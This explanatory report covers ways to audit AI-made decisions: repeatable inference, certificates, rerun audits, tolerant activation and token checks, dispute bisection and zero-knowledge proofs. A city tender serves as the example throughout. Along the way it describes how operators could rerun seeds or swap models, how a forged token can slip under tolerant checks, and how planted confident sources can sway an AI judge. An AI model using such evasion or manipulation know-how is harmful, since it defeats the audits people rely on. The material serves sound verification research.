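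Cankaya's tests are consistent with this account. The number of neighbouring requests could change an output, but the content of those requests never did. Cankaya did find races between cores in some software for compressed models, so the older explanation is sometimes right.

To measure how much answers to the same prompt vary, researchers at Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

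They then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, with versions that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one chip took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved version. The researchers had put little work into making the new kernels fast.

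### The cost of exact repetition in 2026

The slowdown has since become much smaller, at least for some models. Xin, Feng and colleagues (*Detent*, 2026) noticed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system finds the few values that govern this choice and fixes them before the service starts. On two models, each spread over four chips, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Without a deterministic mode, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

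The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and built fixed-order kernels into the whole system that trains and runs its models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal overall and negligible for the step that generates text. For that step, the engineers wrote two kernels, one that handles a text on a single processor core and a faster one that spreads it over several, and made both add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek did this mainly to make training easier to debug, but it means a leading developer already has the kind of software a decision certificate needs.

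A "deterministic" switch that works for one model may fail for another. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the software cut up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation. They compared the raw scores for every possible next token, which is stricter than comparing texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 cases when it processed a text in one go instead of token by token. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. The researchers' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other parts, that scheduling can't change its results. It is slower than the normal modes of both programs.

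Output is harder to reproduce across different chips than across different batches. Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on four sets of problems, using three generations of NVIDIA chips. Depending on the model and problem set, 31 to 100 percent of the problems gave different text on at least two chips, even at temperature zero. Their fixed-order kernels reduced this to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and to a single problem in the other. The kernels had to avoid the chips' specialised matrix units, whose rounding changes between generations and is not documented by NVIDIA.

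Requiring the same type of chip is simpler. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA's H100 chip, all with matching hashes. The older A100 gave slightly different scores, so the design assigns a separate group of verifiers to each chip type. Where exact repetition isn't possible, an auditor can check whether the differences are small enough to have an innocent cause, as *DiFR* (2025) does with a shared seed.

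Cankaya proposes to keep the fast software unchanged and record the batch size at every step, which adds one number per step to the record and lets an auditor reproduce the run exactly. This is enough for Cankaya's purpose, checking what a rival country's data centre has computed, but not for a tender, because the operator could try batches of eight, nine and ten and keep the run in which B got 38. The city would have to fix the batch size in advance, for instance by running the agent alone on its machine, or use kernels whose output doesn't depend on batch size.

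### What a repeatable procedure can still get wrong

A deterministic agent that favours long bids will favour them every time. Qin and colleagues formally define determinism as producing equal outputs for equal inputs, and they point out that a system can meet this definition while giving results the model's designers never intended.

Repeatability also hides how close a decision was. If the agent gives 38 points on one seed in five, a single official score doesn't show that the contract depended on which seed was drawn. The city can reduce that dependence by committing to eleven runs, each with its own seed derived from the same beacon value, and using the median score. The median is 38 only if at least six runs give 38, which happens about 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single run. Publishing all eleven scores would also show the losing bidder how firm the result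 was.

More runs don't reduce sensitivity to wording. If B writes "we guarantee repairs within a day" instead of "repairs take at most a day", the whole distribution of scores may shift. The date in Llama's template is irrelevant to a maths problem, yet it changed the text of many answers. A fixed procedure will reproduce such accidental effects each time it is run.

### AI judges for prediction markets

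People who run prediction markets have a strong reason to fix a procedure in advance. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and somebody has to decide whether it did. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to the holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote in proportion to their holdings. In 2025 traders put more than 200 million dollars into contracts on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket that some called a suit and others didn't. The token holders voted "No", which angered many traders.

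The voters often have money at stake. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a proposal by a company that wants to build an alternative, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found that nine accounts controlled nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter held a position in the market they were judging.

*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes letting a language model decide how a market's contracts resolve. It was published by a16z crypto, which invests in such technology. Whoever creates a contract would commit to an exact model version and prompt on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could inspect both, along with the sources the model may consult, before betting. Hall does not include the random seed, the software or the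 chip. Unless the commitment also covers those, whoever runs the judge can run it several times and publish the answer that makes them money.

Gensyn keeps the vote as a check on the AI and calculates what share of votes, α, should be required to overturn the AI's answer. The calculation depends on ε, the probability that the AI is wrong. If the AI is right, an attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn it. If the AI is wrong, the attacker needs only about 1 − α to stop honest voters from correcting it. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, which is lowest when α = 1 − ε. For an AI that errs 5 percent of the time, the best threshold is 95 percent and the vulnerability is 0.0475. If people with bets can influence the first answer, no threshold guarantees a vulnerability below 0.5. These numbers measure how easy an attack is, not the probability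 that it succeeds.

It is hard to establish how often such a judge errs. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and ran each model three times per question. The best model's majority answer agreed with the final resolution in 89.6 percent of cases. But that resolution came from the UMA process, so the test measures agreement with the voters whose fairness is in doubt. The steadiest model's three runs disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions, and the least steady model's on 36 percent. Someone able to choose among runs would have the most to gain on those questions.

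Locking the model also doesn't protect what it reads. Hall mentions a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to win. Gensyn describes a bet on the temperature in Paris that relied on a single airport sensor. The sensor contradicted every other source in the city, and one trader won over $21,000. A fixed and public judge may make such attacks easier to plan, because a trader can test privately which planted story would change its answer. Gensyn concedes that language models tend to side with the more confident account, so an attacker has reason to plant a story that sounds confident.

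Hall responds to worries about errors by arguing that the model only has to be predictable, since traders who know its quirks can adjust the price for them or stay away. This is reasonable for a bet, which both sides chose to make, but it works poorly for a city's tender, because the residents who pay for the buses can't opt out of a procedure that predictably picks the wrong supplier.

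## Checking a decision by running it again

Once the city has committed to its procedure and made it repeatable, anyone with the right files can check the award to B by rerunning the scoring. Suppose A's director hires an auditor. The auditor starts with the certificate, which contains the hashes of the inputs, the procedure and the award, and then takes five steps.

1. She obtains the bids, the logged messages, the model's weights, the instructions and the software.
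2. She hashes each file and compares the result with the certificate. She also checks that the city published the hash of the procedure before any bids arrived.
3. She looks up the first beacon value after the deadline and computes the seed herself.
4. She runs the procedure on the recorded inputs with that seed.
5. She hashes her output and compares it with the hash in the certificate.

If the two hashes match, the stated procedure produces this award from the recorded inputs. If she gets 37 quality points for B instead of 38, A should have won, and the city has to explain the difference.

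### What the auditor must see and what the check costs

To repeat the run, the auditor needs the weights, the inputs in readable form and the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying commercial language-model services, points out that the customer of a closed model never has these. If the city uses a model with public weights, anyone can download it and repeat the run, but if the city rents a closed model, only the provider can do this, and it would be checking itself.

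The bids are a further obstacle, because B doesn't want A to read its prices and repair methods. The city would probably show the files only to an auditor bound to secrecy. Everyone else would have to trust her, and an auditor can take bribes too. Letting each bidder appoint its own auditor would reduce that risk.

The computation itself is cheap. A model writes its answer one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the answer can run the bids and the answer through the model in a single pass and see which token the model would have chosen at each position. According to *DiFR*, this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer does. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, gives a speedup of up to 100 times. If the three bids run to 300 pages each, they total about 450,000 tokens.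 At a few dollars per million tokens, *DiFR*'s price for generating text, one check of the tender would cost a dollar or two.

The single pass can round numbers differently from token-by-token generation, as Cankaya notes. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore has to generate the answer one token at a time, which is slower, or use fixed-order kernels.

She also needs the same type of chip, or software that imitates it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. In a test on one block of a small model, with a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the chip's to the last bit. Cankaya estimates that imitation takes at least ten times as much computation. That would be tolerable for a single tender, and the program could let an auditor check an old decision after the original chips have gone out of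 use.

If the city trained the model further on its own past tenders, she may want to repeat that training too, since a bribed employee could have slipped in examples that favour B. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested repeating training on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 repeated steps matched the originals bit for bit, and the software needed for this slowed each step by 9 to 11 percent.

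### Checks that tolerate small differences

Where exact repetition isn't available, an auditor can allow for rounding and compare either the model's internal numbers or the tokens it chose.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes each token. At every 32nd token, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones, and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes them and checks each number's exponent, which gives its rough size, and its remaining digits against the record. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart on average.

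In honest runs on different chips and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when they substituted another model. Across four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the check caught every change and raised no false alarms. It took the provider about a quarter of a millisecond extra per token. The researchers chose their thresholds after looking at the errors in these same experiments, which makes the perfect score less impressive, although the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

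In a later comparison, *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC detected only 82.59 percent of the attacks in its tests, while the paper's own method detected 96.02 percent and took 85 percent less time to verify. Ong and colleagues themselves expected small changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect than large ones, and B may need only a small change to the scoring instructions.

Activation checks also have a weakness that matters a great deal for a tender. As *DiFR* points out, they show that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. If a city employee typed "38" into the answer, ran the official model over the finished text and recorded the activations, every number would still match.

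*DiFR* solves this problem by checking the choice of each token. Many programs choose a token by giving every candidate a score, adding a random number derived from the seed, and taking the highest total. Suppose that where B's points appear, the model gives "37" a score of 5.0 and "38" a score of 4.8, and the seed adds 0.9 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The totals are 5.9 and 5.2, so the model should write "37". If the record has "38" instead, the auditor notes a gap of 0.7. If rounding usually moves the totals by a few hundredths, it can't explain that gap. The gap is zero when the auditor's token matches the recorded one. She then averages the gaps over many tokens.

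The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the auditor. With the false alarm rate set at 1 percent of honest batches, the check detected a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory of the text. The only extra work for the provider is to use an agreed seed.

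A second version of the method compares compressed activations. It detected the 4-bit weights from only two tokens and sent 25 to 75 percent less data than earlier fingerprints of this kind. But because it checks activations, it has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

The token check did worse when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in that case, whereas a few thousand tokens were enough on matching hardware. The researchers also had to decide what to count as honest. With that model, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as the compressed memory did, so they excluded it from the honest group in their main results. A city would need to make such choices in its commitment, before the tender.

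Most of these tests are designed to catch a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model on everything, but an official who has taken a bribe may need to change only one token. If the totals for "37" and "38" had been 5.21 and 5.20, a switch to "38" would look just like the small share of tokens that differ between honest runs. A tolerant check is therefore weakest in the closest contests, where the smallest change can alter the result. It can show that the city ran roughly the right model, but checking the score that decides the contract requires repeating the run exactly.

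Ong and colleagues warn that a customer might also exploit the tolerance against an honest operator, by searching for prompts that make rounding errors accumulate until the check fails. A bidder who expects to lose could put such text in its bid and later demand that the city annul the result.

### Auditing at random

A city also makes thousands of small decisions, such as permits and parking appeals, and may not want to repeat them all. It can instead have an auditor check each decision independently with probability *p*. If officials forged *m* decisions and a check always exposes a forgery, she misses a given forgery with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so she catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

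| Forged decisions | 5% audited | 30% audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.99% |

The operator must issue the certificates before it learns which decisions the auditor will check. The auditor can use a later beacon value to select them. In *INTELLECT-2*, the people who lent their computers were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work, and they couldn't tell which pieces the validators would pick, so they had a reason to do all of it properly. This incentive disappears if the operator can recognise the tests. *DiFR* gives the example of auditors who test a service only at temperature zero. A dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

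The chance of catching misreported records depends more on the size of the sample than on the total number of records. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen texts gives a 96 percent chance of catching a provider who misreports one record in a thousand, whether there are a million records or a billion. For a large model, checking that many texts by imitating the chips would take at least thirty server processors a day.

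These figures are reassuring about widespread fraud but much less so about a single bribe, which the auditor catches only with probability *p*. A penalty deters a single forgery only if *p* times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an official can earn 200,000 by typing "38". If the auditor checks 5 percent of decisions, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing more than 4 million. If the auditor checks 30 percent, it would have to be equivalent to losing more than about 667,000. Few officials could pay either sum, although prison and the loss of a career also count as penalties. It makes more sense to audit every large tender, setting *p* to 1, since the check costs so little. Random audits suit small decisions, where nobody can gain much by forging just one.

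### Cheats who fear being caught

This reasoning assumes a covert adversary, one who is willing to cheat but anxious not to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines this kind of adversary for cryptography. Designers of cryptographic protocols had usually assumed either that dishonest parties follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or that they will do anything at all. The first assumption is often too trusting, and protection under the second takes a lot of computation. The covert adversary falls between the two. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

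Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy lets someone cheat successfully with probability *q*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε times *q*. They tied detection to *q* because a party who cheats in one case out of a hundred can't be caught more often than that. When an auditor checks a share *p* of decisions by exact repetition, ε equals *p*.

Accepting an ε below 1 makes protocols much more efficient. Aumann and Lindell built one such protocol for two parties who compute a result from their secret data. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to inspect them. With three copies, and a second safeguard set to match, ε is 1/2. With ten copies, it is about 9/10.

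They also required that the protocol practically never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, they noted, someone caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol. In 2026, critics of a plan to monitor rival countries' data centres argued that a real system would fail this requirement. If alarms often have innocent causes, a cheat can keep his deviations within the range of ordinary errors and wait for the inspectors to get used to dismissing the alarms.

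Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 decisions, one of them forged, with a test that always detects forgery but also flags 1 percent of honest decisions. The test will flag about ten honest decisions along with the forged one, so the guilty official can correctly say that most of the flagged officials are innocent. The city can't punish everyone flagged without mostly punishing honest people, but the audit won't deter anyone if the city excuses them all.

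The objection is much weaker when the checks are exact. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a design for auditing companies that keep their models secret, points out that most of the frauds it considers, such as altering the training data or skipping part of the work, produce a wrong hash or a file of the wrong shape. Rounding can't cause either. An honest provider risks a false alarm only where the auditor must judge whether two numbers are close enough. In simulated audits that used exact repetition, *ReplayAudit* had no false alarms on 15,000 honest records.

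Even with exact checks, a hardware fault can change an output by flipping a single bit in memory. The city can run every decision twice before it signs the certificate, so that a temporary fault would almost always make the two runs disagree. The city would then have little basis for blaming a wrong score on a machine error.

An operator might also claim to have lost the files. Aumann and Lindell considered a similar problem, in which a party stops halfway through a protocol and blames a crash. They argued that a party can save its data to disk before each message and resume after a restart, so their basic definition can treat stopping as cheating. A city could likewise treat missing files as a failed audit, because otherwise losing them would be the easiest way to escape one.

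### Settling a dispute one step at a time

Suppose the city and A's auditor have both run the procedure, and the city reports 38 while the auditor reports 37. The court may not have a machine that can run the model to settle the matter. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how a referee with little computing power can find out who is wrong.

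Both parties divide the run into steps, say 1,024 of them, and commit to a hash of the program's state after each one. The state is everything the program needs to continue. They agree on the starting state, because the bids and the procedure are fixed, but disagree on the final one, so there must be at least one step that they begin in agreement and finish in disagreement. To find such a step, the referee asks both for their hash at the midpoint. If the hashes match, there must be one in the second half, and if they differ, there must be one in the first half. The referee then repeats this within that half. For example, if the city altered the computation at step 700, the hashes would match at step 512, and the referee would search the second half next.

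| Round | Compare the state after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

After ten rounds only step 700 is left, since halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. The referee obtains the state after step 699 and checks it against the hash both parties accepted. The referee then performs step 700 and compares the result with their two claims, at least one of which must be wrong. Doubling the number of steps adds only one round, so a run of about a million steps needs twenty. Canetti and colleagues built a working version for ordinary Windows programs.

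A neural network's state after a single step can take up many gigabytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore narrows a dispute in two stages, first to the training or inference step where the parties diverge, and then to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Because hashes are so short, each party can send up to a hundred at once, which takes fewer rounds than repeatedly halving the search range.

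The referee can often settle the final disagreement without calculating anything. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the hashes they have already accepted. The referee has to do the arithmetic only when they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the result. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

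All this requires exact repetition. Otherwise, two honest parties with different chips would get different results, and the referee would rule against one of them because of a rounding error. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order on different chips. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about twice as long to run. The library handles only 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, while large models usually run on many chips and use numbers with fewer bits. Arun and colleagues estimate that, even with a second party repeating all the work, the total computation is less than ten times that of a single run.

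Some disputes about a tender are about judgement rather than arithmetic. A might accept that the model wrote "38" but argue that B's repair plan doesn't deserve it under the published instructions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) extends the idea of competing parties to questions of human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the debate narrows to a point that a person can decide. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the argument is. The AI systems must be able to spell out their reasoning in steps that careful people could check. That seems feasible for "the plan promises repairs within a day" and harder for "the plan is convincing".

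The referee's method guarantees the right answer only if at least one party is honest. If both parties lie in different ways, the referee will expose one and may accept the other's false result. If they tell the same lie, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. A tender offers some protection, because bidder A lost by a fraction of a point and has a strong reason to run the procedure correctly. But bidders who have secretly agreed to share out the city's contracts won't challenge one another, and C, more than six points behind, may not think a challenge worth the expense. *FlashProve-Next* also objects that if the city rents a closed model, no second party has a copy to run.

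## Proving the computation without revealing the data

The file on a welfare claim may have to stay secret because it can contain medical details, and so may bids or a closed model's weights. An auditor who reruns the decision to check it has to see this data, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

The city, which has all the data, can compute a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that the committed procedure, run on the committed bids, gives the published award. Anyone can check the file, and it reveals nothing else about the bids or the procedure.

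Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always passes the check. Soundness means that a false statement fails, whatever the prover does, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the observer learns only that the statement is true. Its exact definition uses a simulator, a program that is given the public statement but none of the secrets. If the simulator can produce files that look just like real proofs, a real proof reveals nothing about the secrets. A dishonest prover can't forge proofs the same way, because the simulator is allowed to choose the observer's random questions in advance and a real prover isn't.

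### From the scoring rule to equations

Most of these proofs work on whole-number equations that use only addition and multiplication. To prove that B has the highest total, the city first has to write that claim as equations of this kind.

In units of 100,000, the prices are 41 for A, 44 for B and 39 for C. B beats A if

60 × 39/44 + 38 > 60 × 39/41 + 34.

Multiplying both sides by 44 × 41 removes the fractions and gives 164,492 > 164,296, a difference of 196. The same steps for B and C give a difference of 10,608.

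"Greater than" is not an equation either, so the city writes 196 in binary, as 11000100. Each digit *b* must satisfy *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and the digits, multiplied by 128, 64, 32 and so on, must add up to the difference. If A had really won, the difference would be negative, and no row of zeros and ones adds up to a negative number. (To rule out a tie, the city does the same with 195.)

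The city must also show that the lowest price, *L*, is 39. The equation (*L* − 41) × (*L* − 44) × (*L* − 39) = 0 is true only if *L* is one of the three prices, and the binary method shows that no price is below it. With twenty binary digits for each difference, the whole rule can be written as little more than a hundred short equations. Everyone may see the form of these equations, while the prices, the quality points and the intermediate results stay hidden.

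The city could satisfy these equations with invented prices, so it also has to prove that the hidden prices are the ones the bidders committed to before the deadline. To do this, it must also write the hash function as equations, and the hash function needs far more of them than the scoring rule does. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, one step of a common hash function takes 5,344 hidden values.

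### Checking many equations at once

The observer checks all the equations at once. To make this possible, the prover encodes the hidden values in polynomials, arranged so that a certain combination of them is zero everywhere if all the equations hold. If even one equation fails, the combination is a nonzero polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial of degree one million is zero at no more than a million points. The observer therefore picks a point at random and asks for the values there. Solberg draws such points from about 2 × 10^37 possibilities, so a cheating prover with a polynomial of that degree would pass less than once in 10^31 attempts.

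This works only if the prover commits to the polynomials before learning the point. In practice, the prover's program hashes the commitment and uses the result as the random point, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages and the proof is a file that anyone can check years later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the values it discloses reveal nothing about the prices.

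The published statement can still reveal secrets. If the city announces B's total of 91.18 and its 38 quality points, a rival can subtract the quality points from the total to get 53.18 price points, and work out that B's price was 12.8 percent above the lowest. The city should therefore announce only that B won. The proof also hides nothing from the city, which needs the bids to compute it.

### Accountable Algorithms

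*Accountable Algorithms* seems to contain the first full design of this kind for public decisions. Legal scholars wanted agencies to publish their source code, but Kroll and colleagues objected that people can still doubt whether the published rule decided their own case. Someone selected for a tax audit, for example, may wonder whether an official singled her out. Publishing the selection rule would also help tax cheats avoid being selected. The design lets an agency prove procedural regularity while keeping both the rule and the personal files secret.

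The agency first commits to its rule and to a secret number for any random choices. For each person, it then publishes commitments to her data and her result, with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to the data gives that result. The agency opens her commitments to her, so she can check that it used her correct income or date of birth. Everyone else can verify that the same rule decided every case. If a court later orders the agency to open its commitment to the rule, it can't substitute a more defensible rule for the one it used.

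In the US Diversity Visa Lottery, the State Department randomly selects people who may apply for an immigrant visa. *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) uses the faulty 2012 draw to show why such a lottery needs checking. The computer program numbered the entries by region and was supposed to use those numbers to put them in random order. But most of the winners had applied in the first two days, and the department cancelled the results. A losing applicant can't tell whether a draw was fair, had a fault like this one, or was rigged by a bribed official.

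Under the protocol, the department would commit to its program and a secret number, close the entries, and then add a second number drawn in public, so it couldn't control the outcome. It would then prove each applicant's result without publishing anyone else's file.

A simpler scheme doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. In Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012), airport officials choose which travellers to search by committing to a secret number in the morning and adding a number from a public roll of dice. In the evening they reveal the secret, and travellers can check whether the officials followed the rule. This works because the officials no longer need the secret once the day is over. A tax office wants to use its selection rule again next year, so it needs a proof that keeps the rule hidden.

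Other papers apply the idea to different secrets. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes proofs that secret records obey secret rules, with protection against backdating. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* does something similar for confidential court proceedings and lets the courts choose how much detail each proof reveals. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) come closest to the case of a tender. They show how to commit to a hidden economic mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, and prove that its outcome was computed properly.

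Proving that an agency followed a rule does not make the rule a good one. Kroll and colleagues say that an agency can apply a bad policy with perfect regularity.

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

In the tender, the scoring rule is easier to prove than the 38 quality points, which come from a language model. To prove that those points were computed correctly, the city has to turn the model's whole computation into equations.

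A model does roughly one multiplication per active weight for every token, so a model with 32 billion weights does about 130 trillion for a text of 4,096 tokens. Almost all of these are part of multiplying large matrices, which a prover can check without redoing the multiplications. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, it multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the results, since a wrong *C* would almost certainly give a different answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a construction in which the number of equations grows with the size of the two matrices being multiplied. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that means about two million equations, up to a constant factor, whereas writing out the product takes a billion multiplications.

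The steps between the matrix products have no such shortcut. A model uses exponentials to determine which earlier words to attend to, divides by square roots to keep its numbers in range, and rounds constantly. These operations are hard to express as additions and multiplications. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such steps can account for most of the equations. Provers usually handle them by showing that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table of correct pairs. Solberg needs 108 billion of these table lookups for one text of 4,096 tokens.

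Proof systems also do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed prime. With a prime of 101, 60 + 50 gives 9, so a cheat could pass off 9 as the true sum. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because numbers of that size fit graphics chips well, and a single sum inside a large model can reach a quarter of that. The design therefore includes a proof that no relation it checks can wrap around. In one test on a small model, a forged computation that exploited a wrap changed every token of the answer. The finished system rejects this forgery, but a slightly looser check would have accepted it.

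Floating-point rounding is a further difficulty because a proof covers an exact function. Researchers therefore replace the ordinary model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but the two versions don't always produce the same text. On samples of Wikipedia text, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. *FlashProve-Next* treats this as a basic flaw, since the proof covers the whole-number version while customers get answers from the original.

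The objection is serious for a company that already serves millions of people with the ordinary version. A city can avoid it by committing to the whole-number version and using that to score the bids, which also makes the procedure exactly repeatable. The remaining drawback is a loss in quality, which looks tolerable. On two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test and 1.7 points lower on school maths problems. When handling one request at a time, Solberg's software generated text slightly faster than a standard program running Qwen2.5-32B in a compressed format.

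### How far the provers have come

zkLLM, the best-known system for language models in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, after a one-off commitment to the weights that took 986 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to check. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, which is roughly a hundred times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model, in under 25 seconds on an ordinary processor.

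Some estimates of proving time from that period were too high. *DiFR* repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes that every token takes the full 803 seconds. But a prover who already has the finished answer can cover all its tokens in a single pass, just as an auditor can when rerunning it.

Two systems that handle models large enough to be useful appeared in November 2026. The AI company Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from two universities and the company StarkWare, and released the code. Solberg released Sable, which runs on one graphics card.

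| System and model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB each | 17–21 s each | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
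| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s | No |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which keeps the work manageable. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve takes about a fiftieth of zkLLM's time, partly because it runs on a newer chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. Its one-off commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

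Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, the factor is 41 to 50 when measured against Solberg's own software, and about 90 against faster commercial-grade software. That would be too expensive for a chatbot, but a city awards few large contracts, and Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

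A company called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't published its code. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that Attestable's announcement doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders can't assess the company's security claims.

Proving may become faster still. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the layers with hashes, so many machines can share the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists designs for special-purpose chips, including one reported to produce a whole proof 586 times faster than a 32-core processor.

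### Whether the city could use them

The main obstacle for the tender is length. The three bids total about 450,000 tokens, but Sable's longest proof covers 16,384, or about 33 pages, and FlashProve's limit is 1,024, or about two pages. With Sable, the city could write its procedure so that the model scores the bids in 28 pieces. At 398 seconds and 28 cents each, the proofs would take a little over three hours on one card and cost about eight dollars. But the model would never process a whole bid at once, so it might miss a contradiction between page 10 and page 250.

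Neither system would keep the bids secret either. Their designers intended them for a customer checking the answer to her own question, so whoever checks a FlashProve proof needs the question as well as the answer. A's director would therefore need B's bid, which the director isn't supposed to have. In principle the prover could hide the bid the way FlashProve hides the weights, and prove that the hidden bid matches B's commitment, but someone would have to build that. Sable hides nothing reliably. Each of its proofs leaks a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

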